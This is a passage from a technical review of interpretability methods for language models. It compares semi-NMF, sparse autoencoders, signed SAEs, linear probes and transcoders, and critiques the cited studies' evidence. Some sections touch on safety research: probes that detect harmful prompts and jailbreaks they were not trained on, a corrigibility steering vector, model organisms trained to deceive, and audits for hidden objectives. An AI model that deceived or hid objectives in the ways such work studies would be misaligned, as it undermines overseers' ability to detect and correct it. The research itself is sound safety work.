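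The squared error is already down to 0.11. The second step multiplies the 0.5 in $Y$ by $\sqrt{1.4} \approx 1.18$, which raises it to 0.59, and adjusts the other nonzero entries slightly. Repeating the two steps leads, apart from the scale of each component, to an exact solution:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

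The third token is the sum of the two components, which cancel in the second neuron. Semi-NMF therefore loses part of NMF's appeal, because components can cancel even though their coefficients are non-negative.

The components $(2, -2)$ and $(0, 1)$ also reproduce $A$ exactly, with coefficients $(1, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ for the three tokens. Barez and colleagues note that plain NMF has a unique solution under certain assumptions, for example that each component appears almost alone in at least one token. Our first solution meets that condition, but semi-NMF still has infinitely many other exact solutions, and which one it finds depends on the starting guess. A good fit is therefore no evidence that semi-NMF has recovered the model's own features.

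### What it shares with a sparse autoencoder

The columns of $Z$ correspond to an SAE's write directions, and the columns of $Y$ to its latent values. Both methods reconstruct an activation as a weighted sum of directions, where the weights are non-negative but the directions can have entries of either sign.

Semi-NMF has no trained encoder, so it has to solve for the component values of a new token with $Z$ held fixed, while an SAE computes its latent values in one pass. However, each row of $Y$ shows which tokens contributed to a component. Semi-NMF also has no penalty on the number of components active on a token, and its dictionaries are usually small.

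Without sparsity, requiring non-negative coefficients restricts the fit very little. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reach any point in a plane with non-negative coefficients, and in general $r$ directions can cover $r-1$ dimensions. The best semi-NMF with $r$ components therefore fits at least as well as PCA with $r-1$ components and no better than PCA with $r$, provided that neither method subtracts the mean. If semi-NMF components are easier to interpret than principal components, better reconstruction is not the reason.

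### Groups of neurons

The most detailed test on language models comes from Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They factorized the activations of MLP blocks, the layers of neurons inside a transformer. Each neuron $j$ adds its activation times a fixed vector $v_j$ to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. A component $z$, which is a pattern over neurons, therefore has its own direction in the residual stream:

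$$f = \sum_j z_j v_j$$

At every training step, the method kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each component (5% for GPT-2). Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so each of its components contains about 143 neurons. This limits how many neurons belong to a component, whereas an SAE limits how many components are active on a token.

Shafran and colleagues decomposed Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small into 100 to 400 components per layer. They fitted the components to only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. Unless those sentences averaged more than 70 tokens, the data had fewer tokens than a Llama layer has neurons.

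The first test was concept detection. GPT-4o-mini described each component from the tokens with the largest coefficients, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that did not. The component's score is the logarithm of its average peak similarity to the fitting sentences divided by its average peak similarity to the others. More than three quarters of the components scored above zero. In Llama, with 100 components, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, these scores correspond to typical ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6. The factorization did about as well as public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same 200 sentences.

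The second test was steering, which means adding a component's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. Shafran and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the prompt "I think that" and added one component at a time, with both positive and negative signs and at seven strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated the outputs from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and for fluency, and the score combines the two ratings. The researchers kept the best combination of strength and sign for each component. Semi-NMF scored higher than the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised baseline that takes the average activations on 72 sentences about the concept and subtracts the average on 72 neutral sentences.

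The absolute scores were low. In Llama, semi-NMF averaged 0.10 out of 2 in the first layer and 0.45 in layer 23, its highest score across the five layers. With 100 components and a standard deviation of 0.32 in layer 23, a gap between two methods there would have to be about 0.09 to be clearly more than noise. Limiting each component to fewer neurons seems to help, since scores fell in all five layers when components could keep 10% of their entries, with layer 23 falling to 0.34.

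I think these results support the usefulness claim for small, targeted jobs, but they are weak evidence that semi-NMF is better than SAEs in general. Researchers usually train SAEs on billions of tokens. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 small SAEs to find workable settings, and they report that the small dataset made training unstable, with many latents active too often or never. The public SAEs had enough data, but they compared 100 random latents from these SAEs, whose dictionaries have to cover all kinds of text, with components fitted to 20 clean concepts. They also left out PCA and ICA because earlier studies had found them worse than SAEs, but one of those studies was the 2023 comparison whose ICA baseline, as described above, was probably too weak.

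The tests also provide little evidence about recovery. For later layers, the steering test used descriptions based on the words that a direction promotes in the output, not on the text that activates the component. A component could respond to one concept, promote another, and still pass both tests.

### How components merge

Adding components generally improved the detection scores but lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma. To see how narrow components relate to broad ones, Shafran and colleagues factorized $Z$, then repeatedly factorized the result, using 400, 200, 100 and 50 components in turn. On 200 generated sentences about units of time, GPT-2 Small's components for particular days merged into broader ones, such as "weekend", and then into "day of the week". This merging is the reverse of the splitting seen in larger SAEs.

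An intervention on GPT-2 Large gives some evidence that the model uses these groups. Amplifying the neurons shared by all seven weekday components raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to one day raised that day's score, by 0.5 for Tuesday and 4.5 for Thursday, and lowered the scores for other days in 40 of 42 cases. But the researchers measured only day names, so the shared neurons may also promote months or other words.

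Shafran and colleagues also tested the hierarchy more broadly, using 873 sentences and two levels of 500 and 200 components. They compared the words promoted by each broad "parent" component with those promoted by its narrower "children". In Llama, the parent's top 50 words included 46% of the words in its children's top tens, compared with 5% for randomly chosen children. The figures for Gemma were 37% and 0%. They call this strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the model's activations. But the least-squares step makes each parent a weighted combination of the lower-level components, so amplifying a parent should roughly amplify its children too. Merging random groups of components would be a better control, because a parent made that way might also promote its children's words.

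### Larger factorizations

Shafran and colleagues used at most 500 components and say that scaling the method up needs more engineering. Barez and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with that study, conclude that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison on a vision model in *DUNE*, testing 11 ways of decomposing the 768-dimensional final layer of DINOv2, including their own new method. Most methods had 6,144 components. Vision-language models judged how coherent each component's top images were, and a separate coherence score used DINOv2's own representations. The accuracy column gives image classification accuracy when a method's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations.

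| Method | Judges' rank (of 12) | Coherence score | Explained variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 9 | 36.2 | 100% | 84.3% |
| PCA (192 components) | 5 | 33.0 | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 1 | 51.2 | 57.2% | 78.3% |
| TopK SAE | 8 | 47.6 | 88.6% | 82.2% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 3 | 56.9 | 90.3% | 82.9% |

The judges ranked semi-NMF first, but it explained much less of the variance than the SAEs in the table. They also ranked PCA above the TopK SAE, even though PCA's coherence score was lower than that of the original neurons, so I would not put much weight on the ranking.

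As argued above, 769 components are enough to reproduce any 768-dimensional activation exactly, so the poor reconstruction must come from how the researchers fitted the factorization or computed its coefficients. The components semi-NMF found may be readable partly because they leave out the 43% of the variance that is hardest to describe. Bağcı and colleagues also classify semi-NMF as unstable between runs, as its lack of a unique solution would suggest.

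### Are features one-sided?

Semi-NMF and SAEs both assume that a feature is either absent or present in some positive amount. If a model instead stored "too high" and "too low" as opposite ends of one direction, both methods would need two components to represent that direction.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had early trouble with steering vectors. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) used 340 pairs of prompts to Gemma 2 2B to build a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The vector is the average activation on corrigible answers minus the average on the opposite answers. When they passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE, the strongest latents were almost the same as for a vector of zeros, mainly because the steering vector was so short that the encoder's offsets outweighed it.

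The sign constraint caused a second problem. Of the latents active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the opposite answers, so the steering vector should contain negative amounts of them, which an SAE cannot represent. The constraint can also produce false activations. The steering vector pointed away from the direction of latent 14004, which was active on the opposite answers. That direction has a cosine of −0.82 with the direction of latent 3517, so pointing away from one means pointing towards the other. The SAE therefore showed latent 3517 as active, even though it was rarely active on either set of prompts.

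This finding does not show that features are two-sided, because the difference between two activations can contain negative amounts of features that are never negative in the activations themselves. Mayne and colleagues make this point and suggest decomposing each activation first, then subtracting one decomposition from the other. Their result is a reason for caution when using SAEs on vectors that are not activations.

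*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the non-negativity constraint in SAEs is a design choice. It derives the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders as single steps of a standard sparse coding algorithm, each with a sparsity penalty that also forbids negative coefficients. Dropping that condition from TopK gives an SAE that keeps the $k$ values of largest magnitude, whatever their sign. The paper gives an example of one latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", and reports better reconstruction than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs across four language models. Some improvement is expected, because at the same $k$ and dictionary size a signed code can represent everything that a non-negative one can, and more.

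A fairer comparison gives the signed SAE half as many latents. By the description-length formula given earlier, a sign costs one bit per active latent, and so does doubling the dictionary:

$$B + 1 + \log_2 M = B + \log_2 (2M)$$

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) compared signed and non-negative SAEs at three places in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, a signed SAE with 16,384 latents explained between 0.8 points less and 2.2 points more of the variance than a non-negative one with 32,768. But in all six cases, at least 35% of the larger SAE's latents were dead, meaning they never activated. In one case at least 82% were dead, which left fewer than 6,000 working latents. So the signed SAE did not always have the smaller working dictionary, and the similar results are weak evidence that the models' features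 come in opposite pairs.

Wieciech and colleagues tested more directly whether the two sides of a signed latent mean opposite things. In a blinded audit, they found that nameable opposites were rare, both for their SAE and for the others they tested. But a single signed latent could push the model's output in two directions, which a pair of "opposite" non-negative latents did not do. The ICA result for "king" and "queen" also fits the idea that features are one-sided, since only "queen" had a strong gender component.

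The sign constraint is useful if the positive and negative sides of a latent are usually unrelated. For example, Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored four separate features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. A non-negative dictionary with four latents recovers all four features. A signed dictionary with two latents reconstructs the same data, but it merges each pair into one latent with two unrelated meanings.

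## Linear probes and downstream tasks

PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs all split activations without labels. Someone who knows which concept to detect, such as a harmful request, can label some examples and train a linear probe. If SAE latents are the concepts a model works with, they should make those concepts easier to detect, at least when labels are scarce or unreliable. The largest tests so far have found no such advantage, and researchers disagree about what this result implies.

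### Training a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects $N$ texts, sets $y_i = 1$ for texts that contain the concept and $y_i = -1$ for the rest, and records the model's activation $x_i$ for each text, often at the last token. Logistic regression, the usual method, finds the direction $w$ and offset $b$ that minimize

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

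The first term is small when $w \cdot x_i + b$ is large and positive for texts with the concept, and large and negative for the others. The second term keeps $w$ short, which limits overfitting. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random text with the concept a higher value than a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

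A probe on SAE latents uses the same regression on the values of $k$ latents, usually chosen as in the sparse probing score. A single latent from a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE gives a flat boundary, so a probe on it is a linear probe restricted to the SAE's $M$ directions. An ordinary probe can use any direction, so with unlimited labels the best linear classifier is at least as accurate as the best single latent. Several latents together can form a bent boundary, so this need not hold for larger $k$.

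The restriction might still help when labels are few. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit almost any set of 10 labeled examples, whatever the labels are, and only the penalty on $w$ steers it towards a sensible direction. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and each irrelevant latent is active on a random half of the texts. On average, $16{,}384/2^{10} = 16$ irrelevant latents match 10 labels by luck, but only $16{,}384/2^{20} = 1/64$ match 20 labels. If one latent represents the concept, 20 examples are therefore enough to identify it.

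Similar arguments apply to other difficult conditions. If the concept is rare in the training data, there are few positive examples to learn from. If some labels are wrong, a dense probe can fit the mistakes, whereas a probe on a few meaningful latents mostly cannot. If the kind of text changes after training, a dense probe may have relied on patterns that no longer hold, while a latent for the concept itself should still work. These arguments all assume that the SAE has latents close to the target concept.

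### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested these expectations on 113 yes-or-no datasets, the collection behind the sae-probes score that Chanin recommends. The tasks range from simple ones, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to hard ones, such as deciding whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They used last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

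An early finding fit poorly with the idea that sparsity would help. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, and so did using more latents. Dictionary size made little difference.

In their main test, Kantamneni and colleagues measured whether adding SAE probes to the five baselines improves performance. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with the SAE probes included. The difference between the two test AUCs is the gain from adding SAE probes when the method is chosen without seeing the test results.

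That difference can be negative. Suppose the best baseline has a true AUC of 0.90 on some dataset, the SAE probe has 0.89, and the gap measured on validation data has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The SAE probe then looks better about 31% of the time, and including it lowers AUC by 0.003 on average. SAE probes are worth adding only if they beat the baselines by a clear margin on at least some datasets.

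With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected a gain with so much data, and looked for one in four harder regimes:

- **Few labels:** 20 training set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** the concept appeared in anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples.
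- **Noisy labels:** they flipped up to half of the training labels and tested on clean ones.
- **Shifted data:** for eight tasks, they changed the test texts, for example by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

In the first two regimes, they repeated the test with and without SAE probes. An SAE probe was the top choice on as many as 40 datasets at a single setting, but including SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any setting. In the last two regimes, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better on average with noisy labels, and often worse on shifted data.

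The researchers examined why the probes failed on shifted data. One precise, easily described latent detected the English phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the test sentences were in French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Another possible cause was that the probes relied on irrelevant latents. To test this, the researchers had a language model rank each probe's eight latents by relevance, using their descriptions, and dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. A third task seemed to need all eight latents.

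The same two lead researchers had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in a forum post, signed Subhash and Josh, that covered more than 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. With very noisy labels, they won on more than 60% of datasets. The post recommended adding SAE probes to a practitioner's toolkit, but it now opens with a note that the results have become "substantially more negative".

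Counting wins was part of the problem, because the SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses on small training sets. Practitioners would benefit from the wins only if they could predict where the wins would occur, and the later test measures whether they can. The post had also used test results to choose the strongest baseline for each dataset and the SAE used throughout, but practitioners would not have those results when choosing.

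### Where the baselines caught up

One clear attraction of SAE probes is that people can read the descriptions of the latents they use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to use this to find faults in datasets.

One dataset mixes text by people with text by ChatGPT. A single latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it activated mainly on periods and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts ended in a period more often, and the human texts in a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about who wrote the text. But an ordinary logistic regression probe also revealed this flaw. When the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

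The other case was CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels did look ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from CoLA's labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. Again, logistic regression found similar mislabeled sentences.

The latent beat logistic regression on the sentences where the vote and the original labels disagreed. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a classifier can do well on those sentences simply by having learned the original labels less closely. A probe that reproduced CoLA's labels perfectly would get all of them wrong, while random guessing would get about half right. Across all the sentences, the latent and the other classifiers had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels, so the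 latent must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA had labeled correctly.

A third apparent advantage came from using the whole text instead of the last token. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset when both used the maximum value over all tokens. Taking a maximum suits latents, since each one is meant to signal that something is present. It makes little sense for the raw entries of an activation, which have no such meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a fairer baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

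$$\sum_t \alpha_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ is the learned direction that detects the concept, and $q$ is the learned direction that sets the weight of each token. SAE probes limited to the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over tokens raised this to 19.6%, and adding the new baseline lowered it to 8.7%. The paper gives 60 datasets for this experiment, but the percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46. With either total, these changes involve only a few datasets.

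Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE released between 2023 and 2024 and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. They call the study one data point on the usefulness of SAEs and "not a wholesale critique", since probing is only one possible use.

### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a closer study of one practical task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, including when the prompt contains a jailbreak. A jailbreak is text designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The study is not fully independent of the previous one, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

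The training set had 4,046 prompts, combining harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful requests and used two tricks that make a harmful-looking prompt harmless, such as asking only how many words it contains. They trained the probes on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two harmless tricks that were not in the training data.

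The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they lost accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to do better than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, reasoning that a few meaningful latents would pick up less that was specific to the training data. They suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat text, but training them further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

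Another experiment helps to locate the loss. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of latents. The AUC fell by only 0.002 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.048, to about 0.95, on unfamiliar ones. At that AUC, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct seems to contain information that helps with unfamiliar prompts, and the SAE's explained variance would not reveal this.

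The SAEs did help clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, so the final scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed. The team thought they could probably have found the problems another way with more time.

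Smith and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap and expect that a mixture of them is responsible. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. The model may use such concepts, but the SAE may miss or distort them. The SAE may also represent misleading patterns in the training data as well as it represents the real signal, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the real signal.

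The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority in favor of other subjects, including model organisms of deception, which are models that researchers train to deceive. They considered their own result "disheartening" but not enough to justify this decision, which also rested on other groups' negative results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge. They kept SAEs as a tool and expected them to remain useful for exploring puzzling model behavior. Google DeepMind has since released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its newer Gemma 3 models, which is compatible with the decision because the decision was about improving the method.

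### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. It used two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so some latent supposedly represented each one. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. It also wrote harder test examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

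For steering, the researchers changed the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores $3/(\tfrac12 + 1 + \tfrac12) = 1.5$, and an answer with any zero rating scores 0.

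The table gives averages over the four layers. ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method, which uses labeled examples to learn one direction for both tasks. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small addition to its weights. The bag-of-words classifier only counts words and does not use the model.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
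| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not tested |

The two SAE rows show that the descriptions caused much of the trouble in detection. When Wu and colleagues used the labeled examples to pick a better latent for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the best method. So the dictionaries usually contained a latent that detected the concept well, but the descriptions pointed to the wrong one. They acknowledge that the poor SAE scores are partly due to the automatic descriptions, which favor particular words over abstract ideas.

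The bag-of-words score also makes the detection results less informative about models. It was almost as high as the best latent's score, so the vocabulary of the synthetic texts must have contained strong clues. A method could therefore score above 0.9 without finding anything the model represents.

Picking latents with labels did not improve steering. Good detection did not predict good steering elsewhere in the table either, since the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. Prompting steered better than all the methods that change activations.

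In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball", and matched latents with the tags that the latents' activity best predicted. They kept at most the 50 best matches for each forum, then steered Gemma-2-9B with those latents and scored the answers as AxBench does. On several forums, the latents did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline and far better than the SAEs in the original study, but prompting still did best.

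The result shows that some latents steer well. It is less clear that SAEs have caught up with LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on the original concepts, probably because simple tags are easier to work into an answer, and LoRA might have done so too. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the SAEs nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, and easier topics do not explain that. But their method chooses the concepts as well as the latents, so someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no good latent for it. They describe steering with latents as a controlled form of damage to the model, more useful in research than in products.

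They say one difference between the studies is that AxBench used a single steering strength for all latents. But according to Wu and colleagues, AxBench chose the strength separately for each concept, so this probably explains little of the improvement.

### Whether the tests are about SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind study that it tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts. Even a perfect SAE, with understandable latents and nothing missing, might not give sparse probes that generalize much better than dense ones. If so, the negative result is a reason to doubt this application of interpretability, rather than SAEs in particular.

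Both teams partly agree. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind are now less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. The DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, since they would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close to the linear probe.

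The experiment on reconstructions favors the DeepMind side. Marks's argument about sparse classifiers does not apply to that probe, because it could use every latent. It still lost 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts, whereas with a perfect SAE it would have lost nothing. The "living room" latent is less clear evidence for that side. If the model has a feature for the English phrase, an ideal SAE might well contain a latent for it, and a probe that chose this latent from English examples would fail on French text in the same way.

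Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents. In earlier work, he and colleagues took a classifier that predicted a person's profession partly from gender, and removed the latents that people judged to be about gender. This needed no examples that separated gender from profession, which a supervised method would normally need. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on this task. Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment with dropping irrelevant latents was a small automated version of the same idea, and it helped a little on two of three tasks.

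### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Peng and colleagues reply differently, citing uses such as the headline study mentioned in the first section. In detection and steering, a person names the concept at the start. Someone who asks why certain headlines attract readers cannot train a probe, because they don't yet have a concept to label.

They also explain why unreliable latents do less harm in this kind of work. If a latent suggests that headlines about protest attract readers, a researcher can test that by labeling headlines for protest directly, without using the latent again. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines can therefore still lead to the right hypothesis, even though it would be a poor detector of those headlines.

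The best evidence comes from a study led by Rajiv Movva, who is also an author of the position paper. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected latents that predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of word sequences, direct prompting of a language model, or the same procedure without the SAE. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. However, the people who proposed the method also ran the comparison, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that an advantage can shrink when someone builds a better baseline.

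The evidence from dataset cleaning is mixed. Researchers used latents to spot the periods in the ChatGPT text and the question marks in the harmless prompts. They also found the periods with an ordinary probe, by looking at the text on which it responded most strongly. However, a probe combines everything it uses into one direction, so a flaw that is only the second or third most important clue might stay hidden, while an SAE could show it as a separate latent. This advantage is plausible but needs a direct test. Marks adds that searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative to SAEs in an auditing exercise, where investigators look for a hidden objective in a model.

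The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. One of the DeepMind researchers told Marks that most of the interesting applications of SAEs are in discovery, but was undecided about whether discovery should be the field's central focus.

### What a better probe implies about the model

These comparisons show that, for detecting a concept with labeled data, a linear probe takes little compute and usually works at least as well as a sparse autoencoder, so the usefulness claim fails for that task. They are weaker evidence about the recovery claim, because people chose the concepts.

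Another commenter on the DeepMind study made this point by supposing that the model represents "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always coincides with what people label as harmful. An SAE that found this feature would be right about the model but would still predict the human labels less accurately than a probe trained on them. To avoid this problem, the commenter suggested predicting the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of a human label.

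The AxBench results support the distinction between detecting a concept and finding the model's own direction for it. If the model used a probe's direction, adding that direction to the activations should strongly affect what the model writes, but it had less effect than a poorly chosen SAE latent. Likewise, an SAE that scores well may not have found the model's own directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a dictionary method whose components change less between training runs. On the same 113 tasks, using one or five components for each, it does about as well as the strongest SAEs. As with the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared, similar scores don't necessarily mean that the dictionaries are similar.

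Probe accuracy is even weaker evidence about superposition. In the earlier example, three features are stored in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time, a linear probe can detect feature 1 perfectly, since $d_1$ points to the right and the other two directions point to the left. Perfect detection is therefore possible with or without superposition.

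A probe can run into trouble when features appear in new combinations. Suppose the training texts contain features 1 and 2 together or features 2 and 3 together, with varying strengths. The direction perpendicular to $d_2$ gives a reading proportional to

$$a_1 - a_3$$

because feature 2 contributes nothing to it. In the training data, one of these two strengths is always zero, so the sign of the reading shows perfectly whether feature 1 is present. On a text with features 1 and 3, the probe is wrong whenever feature 3 is the stronger. No other linear probe can get all three combinations right. The activations without feature 1 fill a wedge between $d_2$ and $d_3$, the activations with it fill the rest of the plane, and no straight line separates a wedge from everything around it. In a layer with three dimensions, a probe that reads $a_1$ alone would be right every time, although training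 on only two of the combinations might not find it.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes fail on held-out combinations of known features when there are more features than dimensions. In its toy example, SAEs also fail to recover the features, even with full supervision. Sparse coding succeeds. It searches for the best feature strengths for each input instead of computing them in one pass. The experiment suggests that an SAE's encoder can fail even when a sparse description of the data exists.

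A failure of this kind in a language model could be evidence for superposition if researchers could rule out ordinary misleading patterns in the training data. Most probing benchmarks do not deliberately hold out combinations of features. The DeepMind study tested its linear probe on different jailbreaks and tricks from those used in training, and the probe remained almost perfect. This result is only weak evidence against superposition, because a layer in superposition can still give one important concept a direction that little else interferes with.

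## Transcoders and individual neurons

Linear probes and SAEs both describe a model's activations at one layer. A transcoder approximates a layer's computation by predicting its output from its input, so it is a harder test of whether a dictionary has found parts that the model uses. But the layer already has parts of its own, its neurons, and recent studies have found these to be a stronger baseline than most researchers assumed.

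### Predicting a layer's output

Most transcoders imitate an MLP block, which reads a vector $x$ from the residual stream, passes it through a layer of neurons and adds a vector $y$ to the stream. A per-layer transcoder reads the same $x$ and predicts $y$ through a sparse dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

Training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

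*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes transcoders as a variant of SAEs that predict the MLP's output instead of reconstructing their own input. As with SAEs, researchers often replace the penalty with a TopK or JumpReLU rule.

Only the sparsity limit stops an SAE from reaching zero error by copying its input. Copying does not help a transcoder, because it has to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Suppose an MLP writes direction $d$ only when features A and B are both present. An SAE trained on the output can find a latent for $d$, but it doesn't show what caused $d$ to appear. A transcoder latent has to read A and B together and then write $d$. For example, it can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of A and B and each is 0 or 1. Its weights give a rule for writing $d$ that applies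 to every input.

Rules of this kind are convenient for tracing circuits, the chains of components behind a particular output. If latent $i$ writes along $d_i$ and latent $j$ in a later layer reads along $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used this fact to trace circuits through MLPs. They found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

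A transcoder can still predict the right output for the wrong reason. If features A and B always occur together in the training text and the MLP depends only on A, a latent that depends on B predicts equally well. The mistake would show only if A changed without B. Low prediction error is therefore incomplete evidence that the transcoder has recovered the MLP's computation. A stricter test compares how the two respond to small changes in the input.

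A cross-layer transcoder has latents that read from one layer and write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $z^{l'}$ for the latents that read from layer $l'$, the prediction for layer $l$ and the reconstruction loss are

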